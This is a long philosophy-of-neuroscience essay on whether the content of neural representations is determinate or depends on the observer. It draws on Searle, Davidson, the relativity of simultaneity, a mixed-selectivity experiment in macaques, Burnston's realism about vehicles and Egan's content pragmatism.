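Sometimes only the description depends on the observer. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, or 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and the water is the same either way. The label "mixed" for cell R depends on the observer in this sense.

Observers can also select from facts that do not depend on them. If an investigator tests only whether the position of the monkey's hand affects the premotor neurons described earlier, she will miss any effect of the hand's speed, but her choice does not change how the cells fire.

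In other cases, people's choices and attitudes create the fact. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle calls such features *observer-relative* and contrasts them with *intrinsic* features like mass. We might discover objects in nature with the shape of chairs, he writes, but nothing functions as a chair unless someone uses it or regards it as one. *Screwdriver Philosophy* quotes a similar example from his later work, in which an object's physical features are intrinsic but whether it is a screwdriver depends on the people who make or use it.

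The neuroscientists' results show that feature labels are observer-relative in the first two senses, because the labels depend on the choice of variables and experiments reveal some facts rather than others. The results do not show that an investigator gives a neuron its content in the way that a community gives a banknote its value.

Even if investigators did give neurons their content, that content could still be determinate. Searle (1995) points out in *The Construction of Social Reality* that a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people treat it as one, yet it is objectively a five-dollar bill. One shopper can't make it worth ten dollars by deciding that it is. The fuel gauge's content is likewise conventional but definite.

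Bennett (1993) makes a related complaint about Dennett in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Dennett had argued that our mental states get their content from natural selection and that this content is "hence" potentially indeterminate. Bennett writes that he doesn't know what warrants the "hence", and asks why someone who thinks thoughts have their content intrinsically could not allow that some thoughts are vague. Where content comes from and how definite it is are separate questions.

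### The argument, premise by premise

In the argument for indeterminacy below, "the system" means the brain or network together with its history and surroundings, and to "privilege" a set of variables is to make it the right one for stating content.

1. A unit's labels vary with the variable set an investigator uses.
2. Nothing in the system privileges one variable set.
3. A unit has determinate content only if something in the system privileges one variable set.
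4. Therefore the unit's content is indeterminate.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 is meant to support premise 2. The reasoning is that if investigators can switch freely between variable sets, then nothing about the system singles out one of them.

The history of temperature shows why that thought is unreliable. By the middle of the eighteenth century, people could use either the Fahrenheit or the Celsius scale, which put zero at different temperatures. 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50, are not in that ratio. Someone who noticed this might have concluded that no fact settles how many times hotter one thing is than another. But there is a lowest possible temperature, about −273°C, and measured from there, the hotter of the two is only about 3.5 per cent hotter. People's freedom to choose where to put zero was therefore not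 evidence that temperature has no natural zero.

Similarly, an investigator can describe cell R using A and B or using A and C, but she can't infer from this how the brain is organised. Suppose A is a light and B a tone, they reach the brain through separate pathways, and a later stage compares them to produce the signal for C. The brain then treats A and B differently from C, whichever description she uses. This difference might not be the kind that fixes content, but one has to consider it before accepting premise 2.

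Supporters of premise 2 therefore have to show that no fact about the system itself favours one variable set, whether the fact concerns its wiring, its use of a signal, its learning or its evolution. Bennett offers a possible counterexample. He would say that an animal has thoughts about food only if nothing simpler than "it can get food here" unites the situations in which it acts. An animal that brings its tentacles to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical does not qualify, because the presence of the chemical unites those situations. Nor would a frog that snapped only in response to one visual pattern. If Bennett is right, the animal's behaviour can rule out the description "food", whatever an observer prefers.

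A defender of premise 2 might reply that somebody still has to decide which facts matter, since the animal's behaviour favours one description and its evolutionary history may favour another. Egan's remark about the frog suggests a reply like this. The realist then has to explain why one kind of fact matters more than the others for content in particular.

Premise 3 is false as it stands. Cell R can have determinate content even if nothing privileges A and B over A and C, because "A and B differ" and "exactly one of them is present" are accurate under exactly the same conditions. If content is what sets the conditions of accuracy, an investigator who switches between these lists expresses the same content in different words.

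The praise neuron is slightly different. Its rate follows the total of written and spoken praise, and "the total is 5" is accurate in the same conditions as "written and spoken praise add up to 5". But the first laboratory is making a stronger claim if it means that the neuron represents the amounts of written and spoken praise separately. The laboratories would then disagree about the content, and the recordings would be evidence against the first laboratory's claim, because the neuron fires at the same rate whether the amounts are 4 and 1 or 2 and 3.

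Some philosophers distinguish between contents that have the same accuracy conditions. They might say that a person who thinks a glass is half full and one who thinks it is half empty have different thoughts, though both thoughts are accurate if either is. If contents can differ in this way, changing the variables could change the content even when the accuracy conditions stay the same. But we usually tell such thoughts apart by what people then infer, say or feel, and it is not clear what in the firing rate of one cell would correspond to this.

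Premise 3 is more plausible in a weaker form: if different variable sets yield contents that are accurate in different conditions, the unit has determinate content only if something privileges one of them. This premise applies to cases like the frog's cell, in which the choice of variables affects when the animal is wrong, but not to relabelings that only change the description, like those of cell R. The argument's defenders therefore have to rely on cases like the frog's. One could also resist the weaker premise by saying that the unit has several contents at once.

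### Temperature scales

An argument of the same form fails for temperature. The number for the temperature of a glass of water varies with the scale, and nothing in the water privileges Celsius over Fahrenheit. If a determinate temperature required a privileged scale, the water would have no determinate temperature. But the water does have one, so the premise that a determinate temperature requires a privileged scale must be false.

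Donald Davidson used temperature to explain why indeterminacy of interpretation did not worry him. Pietroski (1994) explains the reasoning in *A Defense of Derangement*. There is no fact about which temperature scale is correct, but there can still be a fact about what the temperature is, because different scales can correctly describe the same temperature. Similarly, Pietroski argues, two theories of what a speaker means might both correctly describe the same linguistic ability.

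Davidson's other example, which Pietroski quotes, concerns how much a person values three options. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture everything meaningful about their relative value, so do −17, −2 and 13. Multiplying each number in the first list by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the second list. The options stay in the same order, and the middle one is still exactly halfway between the others. But the second option has twice the value of the first on one list and not on the other. If both lists are equally good, there is no fact about that ratio. Davidson held that indeterminacy shows that "certain apparent distinctions are not significant".

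The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways he applied the idea to language. In one, an interpreter could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, as long as she also takes "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is true under both this interpretation and the usual one.

The other case is more troubling because interpreters disagree about whether a sentence is true. Suppose a woman says, "That emerald is blue." One interpreter decides that she means green by "blue" and has a true belief. Another decides that she means blue and has a false belief. Each can make sense of everything she does. Quine concluded from such cases that there are no facts about meaning, while Davidson thought that there are such facts, which interpreters can describe in more than one way. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy*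 (1995) argues that both this case and the one about reference have equivalents in the theory of measurement.

An interpreter can treat the frog as Davidson treats the emeralds. If the frog's cell represents flies, a frog that snaps at a metal pellet is mistaken about what is in front of it. If the cell represents small dark moving things, the frog is not mistaken about that, but it follows the rule "snap at all such things", which sometimes gets it metal instead of food. Both accounts predict the same snaps, and someone who sees them as two scales will say they describe the same facts.

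But the two accounts disagree about whether the frog misperceived the pellet, so that cannot be one of those facts. Giving it up is a bigger concession than giving up the ratio between two values, because the possibility of error was one of the main reasons for saying that the cell represents anything.

### Simultaneity

Physics provides a case in which an argument of this form succeeded. Before Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905, physicists assumed that any two events either happen at the same time or do not. In the theory, the answer depends on a *frame of reference*, a system for assigning places and times to events that is tied to a particular state of motion. Suppose that lamps at the two ends of a platform 300 metres long flash at the same moment in the platform's frame. A train travels along the platform at 0.6 times the speed of light, *c*. The theory gives the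 time of an event in the train's frame as:

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here *t* and *x* are the event's time and position in the platform's frame, and *v* is the train's speed, for which γ is 1.25. In the train's frame, the lamp the train is heading towards flashes about 0.75 microseconds before the other. This difference remains after allowing for the time the light takes to reach the passengers. In the frame of a train going the other way, the other lamp flashes first.

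This argument has the same form as the earlier ones about neurons and temperature. Whether the flashes are simultaneous depends on the reference frame, nothing in nature privileges one frame, and absolute simultaneity would require a privileged frame. So the flashes are neither simultaneous nor successive in any absolute sense, as most physicists accept.

Converting the water's temperature from 0°C to 32°F changes only the numeral, which nobody thought belonged to the water. Everything people want to know about the temperature stays the same. Physicists can also convert times and distances between frames, but events that are simultaneous in one frame may not be simultaneous in another. A combination of time and distance, (cΔt)² − (Δx)², does stay the same, where Δt and Δx are the differences in time and position between the flashes. In the platform's frame, it is 0² − 300², or −90,000 square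 metres. In the train's frame, the flashes are 375 metres apart and light would travel 225 metres in the time between them, so it is 225² − 375², which is also −90,000 square metres.

This suggests that we can test content by checking whether equally good descriptions of a unit give the same conditions for its being accurate. If they do, as with cell R, choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If they don't, as with the frog's cell, the case is more like simultaneity, and there may be no absolute fact about the unit's content.

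However, physicists had better grounds for calling the competing descriptions equally good. The laws of special relativity take the same form in every frame, which is direct evidence that no frame is privileged, and the theory gives an exact rule for converting between frames. Philosophers and neuroscientists have no comparable theory of content. Nobody has established which descriptions of the frog's cell are equally good, and Neander and Millikan disagree about this.

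Even in physics, the measurements alone did not establish the conclusion. Hendrik Lorentz believed in a privileged frame, that of the ether, the supposed medium of light. A theory with such a frame predicts the same measurements as Einstein's if its laws are suitably chosen. If that theory were true, there would be a fact about which lamp flashed first, but no experiment could reveal it, so simultaneity would be underdetermined rather than indeterminate. Most physicists rejected the privileged frame because it explained nothing.

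Bennett accepts a similar principle for animal minds. He agrees with Dennett that if no evidence settles which of two things an animal believes, we should not say that one is right and we just can't know which. Realists about content can accept the principle and still resist the conclusion if the contents they favour explain something that the alternatives don't, such as why the frog's behaviour succeeds when it does.

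### Content relative to an index

In relativity, simultaneity depends on the reference frame, but within any given frame there is an exact answer to which of two lamps flashed first. Calling the order of the flashes "indeterminate" would be misleading without adding that it is determinate in every frame.

If content depends on an index, such as an explanatory aim, the question "What does the frog's cell represent?" may have no answer until the index is specified. Relative to the aim of explaining the frog's prey-catching mechanism, the answer would be "small dark moving thing". Content would then be indeterminate in the sense that no fact settles it independently of an index. It would not follow that there is nothing to get right or wrong, since a theorist can still give the wrong answer for a given aim.

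An index need not involve an observer either. A frame of reference depends on a state of motion, and the order of the lamps in the train's frame would be the same if the train were empty. Content could be relative in this way too. Suppose a cell sends its signal to two parts of a brain, one that controls the tongue and one that controls escape. Suppose also that the signal's content is "food" relative to the first and "movement nearby" relative to the second. The signal would have these contents whether or not anyone studied the animal. Content that is relative to an explanatory aim does depend on an observer, because an aim always belongs to somebody.

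Specifying what a label is relative to, such as a theorist's aim, doesn't guarantee a determinate answer either. A theorist who wants to explain how the frog survives has reason to prefer "food" to "small dark moving thing". The frog survives because it eats insects that are not poisonous, and her aim doesn't obviously tell her whether to call the content "food", "insect" or "insect that is not poisonous". If the cell responds to a poisonous fly, it is accurate if its content is "insect" but inaccurate if its content is "insect that is not poisonous". To choose between them, she would have to make her aim more precise or find something about the frog that settles the question.

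## Whether one neural state can have several contents

Hacohen and Vishne argue that what a group of neurons represents depends partly on the researchers who study it. They start from mixed selectivity, which has led many neuroscientists to look for representations in whole populations of neurons. They think one state of a population can represent several things at once, but only if each content is relative to something, and that only a researcher can single out what it is relative to. Their main evidence comes from an experiment on two monkeys.

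### Monkeys judging motion or colour

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with two trained macaques, A and F. The monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots for three-quarters of a second. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right while the others jumped about at random, and each dot was red or green. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour. After a delay, the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers varied the strength of the motion and colour signals separately. For monkey A, an average of 5, 15 or 50 per cent of the dots moved together. Both monkeys mostly followed the cued signal, though the other signal had a small effect on their answers.

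The researchers recorded from in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps select and control eye movements. They analysed 388 responses from single neurons and 1,014 from small clusters of neurons. The responses of single neurons typically varied with several of the four variables (motion, colour, cue and choice). A few responses varied with only one variable, but they lay on a continuum with those that varied with several.

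To find the signals in the population, Mante and colleagues picked out the 12 directions in the space of firing rates along which average activity differed most, then used regression within that smaller space to find one axis for each variable. In monkey A, activity moved along the choice axis as the decision formed. It also moved along the motion and colour axes, and moved further when the signals were stronger, even for the signal the monkey was supposed to ignore. Strong irrelevant motion pushed activity further along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength did, but it hardly affected the monkey's choice.

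The axes were at right angles partly because the last step of the analysis put them there. The finding was that motion, colour and choice produced clearly different patterns of activity before that step. In monkey F, the patterns for motion and choice were clearly different, but those for colour and choice were too similar for the analysis to separate. The evidence that one population carries separate signals for all three therefore comes mainly from one animal.

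Neuroscientists also disagree about how much of the irrelevant signal normally reaches decision-making areas. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* agrees with Mante and colleagues that the brain does not block this signal beforehand, but notes that several other studies support the opposite view. If the brain did block it, the prefrontal population would carry mainly the relevant signal, and the case for two simultaneous contents would be weaker.

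### From two contents to the researcher's focus

Hacohen and Vishne take the experiment to show that a single prefrontal state represents both motion and colour. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Representation is exclusive: a vehicle that represents X represents only X.
2. One state of the prefrontal population represents motion and also represents colour.
3. Both claims can be true only if the state represents motion relative to one factor and colour relative to another.
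4. Nature supplies several such factors, but does not single out any one of them.
5. Researchers single one out by focusing on it, so their focus helps to determine the content.

They compare representation to legal marriage, which in most countries is exclusive, and contrast it with friendship, which is not. Under such laws, a person can have two spouses only if each marriage holds in a different country. Similarly, they think the famous duck-rabbit drawing represents only a rabbit relative to one viewing and only a duck relative to another.

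In the brain, the factors might be two functions that evolution has given the same neurons, or two effects that the neurons have on later stages of processing. Hacohen and Vishne accept that such factors can be fully objective, but they argue that an animal with both functions has them as a pair, and that nothing in nature justifies considering one without the other. "Mother Nature doesn't really do localizations," they write. Only researchers separate the functions, when they study a population's response to motion and ignore its response to colour.

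### What exclusivity rules out

No reply to Hacohen and Vishne seems to be in print yet, but their reasons don't seem strong enough to support the exclusivity premise. One reason is that a neuron that represents red misrepresents whenever it fires at something that isn't red. They also point out that when the dots are green and moving left, a state with the content "red or moving left" is accurate but a state with the content "red" is not. So having one content is different from having the other.

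One state can still have two contents if we can assess the accuracy of each separately. For example, a pin's vertical position on a sea chart shows a ship's latitude, and its horizontal position shows the ship's longitude. If the pin is at the correct height but too far to the right, it shows the correct latitude and the wrong longitude.

The same is true of the pair of neurons described earlier, whose rates add to X and differ by Y. If X is 4 and Y is 2, the rates should be 3 and 1. Suppose noise raises them to 4 and 2. The sum is now 6 and the difference is still 2, so the pair misrepresents X but still represents Y correctly. Hacohen and Vishne themselves value perpendicular coding dimensions because they let a population misrepresent one feature while representing another correctly.

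Mante and colleagues may have found an error of this kind. When the monkeys chose the wrong target, the population's evidence signal tended to point weakly towards the target they chose. The population may have misrepresented the dots, or it may have been accurate because more of the randomly moving dots happened to go that way. The researchers recorded most of the units in separate sessions and combined the recordings afterwards, so their data can't show whether the whole population misrepresented motion while representing colour correctly on a particular trial.

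One could avoid giving the state two contents by giving it a single, more complex one, such as "the dots are mostly moving right and mostly red". Hacohen and Vishne say that a representation of such a combination does not represent either part. This would protect exclusivity without making content relative to anything. But a state with that content is inaccurate if the dots are red and moving left, and we would still want to explain why a monkey that has to judge colour answers correctly. The natural explanation is that its brain represented the colour correctly, and this requires us to assess the parts separately.

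The first two premises may also rely on different ideas of representation. Exclusivity comes from the philosophical idea that a representation is directed at an object, while the claim about motion and colour comes from how neuroscientists talk. Hacohen and Vishne acknowledge in a footnote, citing Favela and Machery's survey, that neuroscientists may not share the philosophical idea. If a population represents motion only in the sense of being a sign of it, representation need not be exclusive, and premise 3 fails.

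### Relative facts without observers

Suppose, though, that representation is exclusive. The marriage example then shows how one thing can stand in an exclusive relation to two others, but it doesn't show that this requires an observer. People make marriage laws, but once the laws exist, both marriages are valid whether or not anybody is thinking about one country at a time.

Some facts rule out alternatives without involving people. In any one frame of reference, two lamps on a railway platform flash either at the same time or one after the other, never both. The answer can differ between frames, and no frame is privileged, but the answer in each frame would be the same if nobody were there.

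Hacohen and Vishne would probably answer that considering one frame by itself is already a choice. They argue that if the two countries in the marriage example united, the person would be married to neither spouse relative to the new country. But uniting the countries replaces two legal systems with one, whereas two functions of a neural population don't merge just because the same animal has both. For a state to represent motion relative to one function, the other function only has to be irrelevant to that relation, not absent or ignored.

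An unqualified statement requires a choice. "The lamps flashed together" is incomplete until we know which reference frame the speaker has in mind, and the researcher's focus may complete "this population represents motion" in the same way. Hacohen and Vishne say that their subject is the representations that neuroscientists' explanations refer to, so this may be part of what they mean. But then the focus determines which fact the researcher states, and that fact may have existed before she stated it.

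They themselves call the researcher's role modest, and say that researchers do not have to define the factors, only to favour one over another. That sounds like selecting a fact to study. The comparison with the drawing makes the role look larger, because an artist makes a drawing for people to look at, and what it represents plausibly depends on how they see it. But a monkey's prefrontal cortex affects where the monkey looks, whatever a scientist thinks about it. Some of the selection also happens inside the animal, since the motion signal has a large effect on the choice when the cue calls for motion and only a small one when it calls for colour.

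Hacohen (2022), in *What are neural representations?*, supports the same conclusion in a different way, by explaining content in terms of Cummins functions. A Cummins function, named after the philosopher Robert Cummins, is what a part contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart contributes both to the circulation of blood and to the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope, and we call one or the other its function depending on which capacity we want to explain. If content depends on Cummins functions, it may depend on researchers' interests even when a state has only one content. But then the theory of function supports the conclusion, and the argument from exclusivity adds little.

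Hacohen and Vishne extend their conclusion to every neural representation, including those with only one content, because they think neuroscience should have a single notion of representation. This extension is only as strong as their argument that content is relative to observers when a representation has several contents. If content in those cases is relative to natural factors instead, a realist can also have a single notion of representation.

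### Two vehicles in the same neurons

The second premise says that one state has two contents, which assumes that motion and colour share a vehicle. Hacohen and Vishne take the vehicle to be the state of the whole population, because most coding dimensions involve many neurons. But the population's position along the motion axis varies with motion, and its position along the colour axis varies with colour. If these positions are separate vehicles, each can have a single content. Similarly, the pin on the chart is one object, but its height and its horizontal position are two different states of it.

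The measures that Pohl and colleagues propose make the distinction precise. Suppose that, for the same pair of neurons, X and Y are independent, each has four equally likely values, and there is no noise. Finding out X takes 2 bits, and finding out the complete state of the pair takes 4. The complete state has a sensitivity of 1 to both X and Y because it reveals both. Its specificity to each is only one half, because each accounts for 2 of the 4 bits. The sum of the two rates, by contrast, has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1 to X, and doesn't change with Y. Something like exclusivity holds for the sum and the difference of the rates, but not for the complete state.

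Hacohen and Vishne could reply that an axis is part of the analysis rather than the brain. A space with hundreds of dimensions has infinitely many directions, and Mante and colleagues looked for the ones that matched their own variables. A single axis for each variable may also be too simple. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, report that the cue, the decision and the sensory signals each occupy several dimensions, and that the code changes during a trial.

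The number of dimensions may not matter much, since a position in a plane could be a vehicle just as a position on a line could. It matters more whether anything in the brain responds differently to changes in different directions. Daniel Burnston, a philosopher of neuroscience, builds his account of vehicles around this question.

### Burnston's realism about patterns

Burnston also relies on the experiment by Mante and colleagues, but to defend a form of realism. He argues against what he calls algorithmic homuncularism, the view that different physical parts of the brain carry different contents and that one part acts on the next in the order an algorithm specifies. On this view, one group of cells in the prefrontal cortex would represent the dots, another would represent the cue, and the two together would produce a third representation, of the choice.

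Burnston sees no division by content in the recordings. Nearly every cell contributes to several signals, so the cells do not form a separate group for each content. The process does not divide into stages either, because every state of the population has a position on all the axes at once. Nicholas Shea had described the same population as having one vehicle for the cue and another, with two dimensions, for motion and colour. Burnston asks why we shouldn't count three vehicles, or one vehicle with three dimensions, and thinks that nothing in the population determines which count is correct.

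He gives further evidence from the orbitofrontal cortex, where researchers had proposed that cells first represent the value of each option and then compute the value of the one chosen. Hunt and colleagues recorded there while monkeys weighed rewards against costs. Some cells seemed to follow the chosen value, but the relationship disappeared when the analysis accounted for how fast activity rose across the population. Rich and Wallis decoded activity from the same region while monkeys chose between two pictures they had learned to associate with rewards. The population alternated between the values of the two pictures, more often when the values were close and the monkeys took longer to decide. Here the same neurons carry different contents at different moments, and the switching happens in the monkey's brain without any change in what the researchers attend to.

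Burnston concludes that vehicles do not have to be separate parts. On his account, a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if changes in the things represented have distinct effects on how the system's activity develops, and those effects enable it to carry out a task function, such as looking at the right target. The vehicles for motion and colour can then use exactly the same neurons. A realist can use this account to reject the second premise of Hacohen and Vishne's argument, because motion and colour have distinct vehicles on it.

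To show how such effects could arise, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network to choose correctly on a similar task, without specifying how it should do so. As Burnston describes it, when the cue called for motion, a brief pulse of motion caused a lasting shift in the network's state towards one of the choices. When the cue called for colour, the state shifted but then returned to where it had been before the pulse. Pulses of colour had a lasting effect only when the cue called for colour.

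Whether the monkeys' brains work in the same way is less certain. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, modelled the monkeys' prefrontal responses and found two mechanisms that fitted the data equally well. In one, the cue changes how activity develops within the population, and in the other, it slightly changes the population's incoming signals. This is underdetermination, since recordings from the areas that supply those signals could favour one mechanism.

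### Where the experimenter's choice comes back

Burnston's account depends on a list of things that vary in the task, and the experimenters wrote that list. They used it early in their analysis, when they grouped trials by motion, colour, cue and choice, averaged over each group, and picked out the 12 main directions from those averages.

Let M be how strongly the motion favours the right-hand target and C how strongly the colour does, with negative numbers favouring the left. Another investigator might instead list the total, T = M + C, and the difference, D = M − C. If M is 3 and C is −1, then T is 2 and D is 4. Changes in T and D also shift the population's activity in distinct directions, which are still at right angles if motion and colour shift it equally far. A monkey can also find the correct answer from T and D. If the cue calls for motion, it should look right when T + D is positive,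 and if the cue calls for colour, it should look right when T − D is positive. So T and D seem to meet Burnston's conditions as well as M and C do.

The two lists are equivalent as complete descriptions of the dots, but they can imply different numbers of errors. Suppose the population's position corresponds to an M of 5 when the true value is 3, while its position for C is correct. This is one error on the first list but two on the second, because the population incorrectly indicates a T of 4 and a D of 6.

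Burnston could exclude T and D with a stricter condition, that the system must be able to use one signal while ignoring the other. The artificial network can do this with motion and colour but not with T and D, because a pulse that changes T or D alone changes both M and C, and one of those has a lasting effect whichever cue is present. The monkeys behaved similarly, in that their choices depended strongly on the cued signal and only weakly on the other.

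The experimenters did help cause this pattern, because they chose what to reward. If they had rewarded the monkeys for following the total, training might have produced a population for which T was the natural variable. But this is an ordinary causal influence, like that of a trainer who teaches a dog to sit. Once the monkeys have learned the task, analysing the recordings in terms of T and D can't change which signals their brains can ignore.

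Caitlin Mace doubts that this kind of realism is secure. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, she criticises Burnston, among other philosophers, and argues that nobody has a principled way to tell when two patterns of activity count as the same vehicle. This might matter for monkey F, whose colour signal was hard to tell apart from its choice signal. It is unclear whether monkey F had the same colour vehicle as monkey A, or any separate colour vehicle at all. Mace also observes that neuroscientists identify a vehicle partly by finding activity that varies with an experimental variable. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that theorists have to look for such a variable. But this concerns how people find vehicles, and a vehicle might exist before anyone has thought of the right variable.

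Even with the vehicles fixed, the label "colour" could refer to two different contents. When Mante and colleagues plotted the colour signal, they sorted the trials by which target the colour favoured rather than by whether the dots were red or green. If the red and green targets change places, the same red dots favour the other side. "The dots are mostly red" and "the colour favours this target" are therefore accurate in different conditions, and a monkey needs information about both to do the task. Comparing trials with the targets in different places could show which of the two the signal follows. Burnston claims only a limited realism, and allows that someone could accept his account of the vehicles and still be a pragmatist about contents this specific.

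## Egan on mathematical content and the interest-relative gloss

Burnston's limited realism is compatible with the view that brains contain real vehicles but that what these represent depends partly on what a theorist wants to explain. Frances Egan defends this view in a series of papers and in her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*. She thinks that neuroscientists can discover which structures a brain contains, what activates them and what they cause, and that there is then nothing further to discover about content.

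In her precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan sums up the book in three claims. First, calling a state a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about, such as a coffee cup or Paris. Second, content is not essential to a state, because the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. Third, people always attribute content for practical reasons, such as explaining or predicting what someone does.

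Egan accepts that brain states stand in many relations to things in the world, such as flies causing the frog's cell to fire. But she denies that any such relation, whether it involves causes, evolutionary history or resemblance, is enough by itself to give the state its content.

### An adding machine

Egan explains the difference between vehicles and contents with a device that adds. Suppose it has two input cells and one output cell, each holding an electric charge. A *realization function* groups the charges into states. For example, any charge between 1.9 and 2.1 units might count as state s₂, and any between 2.9 and 3.1 as state s₃. An *interpretation function* then assigns a number to each state, such as 2 to s₂ and 3 to s₃. The device adds if every pair of input states causes the output state whose number is the sum of theirs, so that s₂ and s₃, for instance, cause s₅.

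The device's electrical states are the vehicles, and the numbers assigned to them are their contents. Only the states cause anything, so the device would work the same way if nobody had assigned them numbers. Egan compares vehicles to genes. Molecular biologists group chemical structures by their power to produce proteins and ignore many other differences between them, but genes are still real. She rejects fictionalism, the view that representations are only a useful fiction, because vehicles are real in the same way and cause things, which a fictional object can't do.

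### Marr's filter

Egan calls the numbers in the adder *mathematical contents*. Her main example from neuroscience is David Marr's theory of how the early visual system finds edges. Marr (1982) proposed that it computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

output = ∇²(G ∗ I)

Here *I* is the light intensity at each point of the image. *G* ∗ *I* is a blurred version of the image, in which each point's value is a weighted average of the intensities around it, and ∇² measures how the slope of the intensity changes from point to point.

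A single row of points shows how this picks out an edge. Suppose the intensities are 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, and the row continues unchanged at both ends. A simple blur replaces each intensity with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's, which gives 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50. Adding each point's two blurred neighbours and subtracting twice its own blurred value gives 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0. The edge lies where the output changes from positive to negative, between the third and fourth points.

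In Egan's description, the inputs to this mechanism represent intensities and the outputs represent rates of change in intensity. The mathematical description includes nothing about edges, or even light. If an auditory system contained the same mechanism and fed it signals from sound, the mechanism would compute the same function, but nobody would say it represented visible edges. Egan uses such cases to argue that distal content, which she calls *cognitive content*, is not essential to a computational state.

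Some philosophers doubt that "mathematical content" is really content. Egan sees little point in asking whether the structures really represent numbers. In the book, she compares the mapping from brain states to numbers with measurement. We can assign the number seven to a seven-gram object, but the object has no interesting relation to the number. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that such a mapping gives little reason to say that the system represents numbers. Coelho Mollo (2017), in *Content Pragmatism Defended*, defends most of Egan's position but drops mathematical content as an unnecessary complication. The doubt doesn't affect her claims about distal content, which is the kind that neuroscientists attribute when they say that a cell represents motion or praise.

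### The ecological component and the gloss

Marr's filter helps an animal see only if sudden changes in light are related to objects in its environment, so a theorist explaining how the animal sees has to include facts about that environment. For instance, if the intensity changes sharply at the same place under several degrees of blurring, there is probably an object's boundary there, or a change in the surface or lighting. Egan calls such facts the *ecological component* of a theory. They include the fact that a structure tends to be active when an edge is present, but not that it represents an edge.

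The ecological component belongs to what Egan calls the *theory proper*, along with the function a mechanism computes, the steps it takes to compute it, and the structures that carry out those steps. She thinks the theory proper fully explains why an animal succeeds at a task and why it sometimes fails. In the frog's case, a theorist could say that small dark moving things make the cell fire, that the firing triggers the tongue, and that most such things near a pond are nourishing flies. When a pellet passes, the same process happens, but the frog gets no nourishment. Egan would say this explains the frog's failure without appealing to misrepresentation.

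The *gloss*, the informal description that accompanies the theory, introduces cognitive content. Scientists usually start by describing a capacity in terms of content, such as knowing where an object is, and the gloss connects the mathematics to that capacity. It also helps them follow information through the system and distinguish its accurate responses from its mistakes. Early in research, a content can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has worked out yet, as when Marr called a structure an EDGE before describing the processes it took part in.

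The philosopher William Bechtel objected that neuroscientists don't treat content as an afterthought. In the 1970s, researchers discovered place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings, and the field then spent decades trying to find out what these and related cells represent. Egan replied that this research had succeeded in finding out what makes each cell fire and how its firing affects the rat's behaviour. In her view, saying that the cell represents a location is a convenient way of reporting these findings.

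A gloss can still be wrong. A theorist could justifiably interpret a brain state as representing the Dow Jones index only if the state tracked the index, which would almost certainly require a causal connection. She also has to show how the system uses the state in the capacity she is explaining. Where several contents meet these conditions, as "fly" and "small dark moving thing" do for the frog, Egan holds that the theorist chooses between them according to her explanatory aim.

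### Mixed selectivity as part of the theory

Egan's distinction places much of the debate about mixed selectivity within the theory proper. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies object that neuroscientists use an experimental variable to find a vehicle and then take that variable to be the vehicle's content. If so, neuroscientists need content to identify the vehicle, and content can't be a mere gloss. Egan answers in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the variables are "objective determinants of content, not content itself". She treats the relation between a vehicle and a variable, which is usually causal, as an essential part of the theory. She and the realist disagree about whether such relations fully determine content or whether it also depends on the theorist's goals.

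On Egan's view, it is a finding about the neuron that its firing tracks the total of written and spoken praise, and "mixed" and "pure" are two ways of reporting that finding. Researchers ascribe content when they say what the neuron represents. Those who study how people keep track of their social standing might choose "praise", while those who study how the brain combines reading with listening might choose "written plus spoken praise". But neither group could justify saying that the neuron represents the two amounts separately, because it tracks only their total, whatever the researchers want to explain.

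Egan could also let experiments determine whether the colour signal in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex follows the dots' colour or the target that the colour favours. In the frog's case, a theorist who already knows that pellets trigger the response can still choose between "fly" and "small dark moving thing".

On Egan's view, whether a monkey's prefrontal activity misrepresented the dots depends on the gloss. This is odd, because a monkey that chooses the wrong target loses its reward whatever anyone says about its brain. Suppose the activity pointed right because more of the randomly moving dots happened to go that way. The activity was inaccurate if its content was "the coordinated dots are moving right", but accurate if its content was "more dots are moving right than left".

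A reader of Egan's precis objected that the theorist's aims can't be confined to the gloss, because the theorist already needs some idea of what the system is for to decide which correlations matter. Even "prey-catching mechanism" is an interpretation, on this view. Egan agreed that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic and that scientists begin with a target described in terms of content, but she denied that their explanation therefore has to mention content. An investigator's aims may lead her to test colour rather than brightness, but a correlation she finds between firing and colour does not depend on those aims.

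### Determinate relative to a gloss

Egan can accept the first premise of the argument for indeterminacy, that labels vary with the investigator's variables. She accepts most of the second, that nothing in the system privileges one set of variables, but she thinks the system rules out many contents, though it usually leaves more than one. She would not extend that premise to vehicles, because she thinks the brain's causal organisation determines what the vehicles are.

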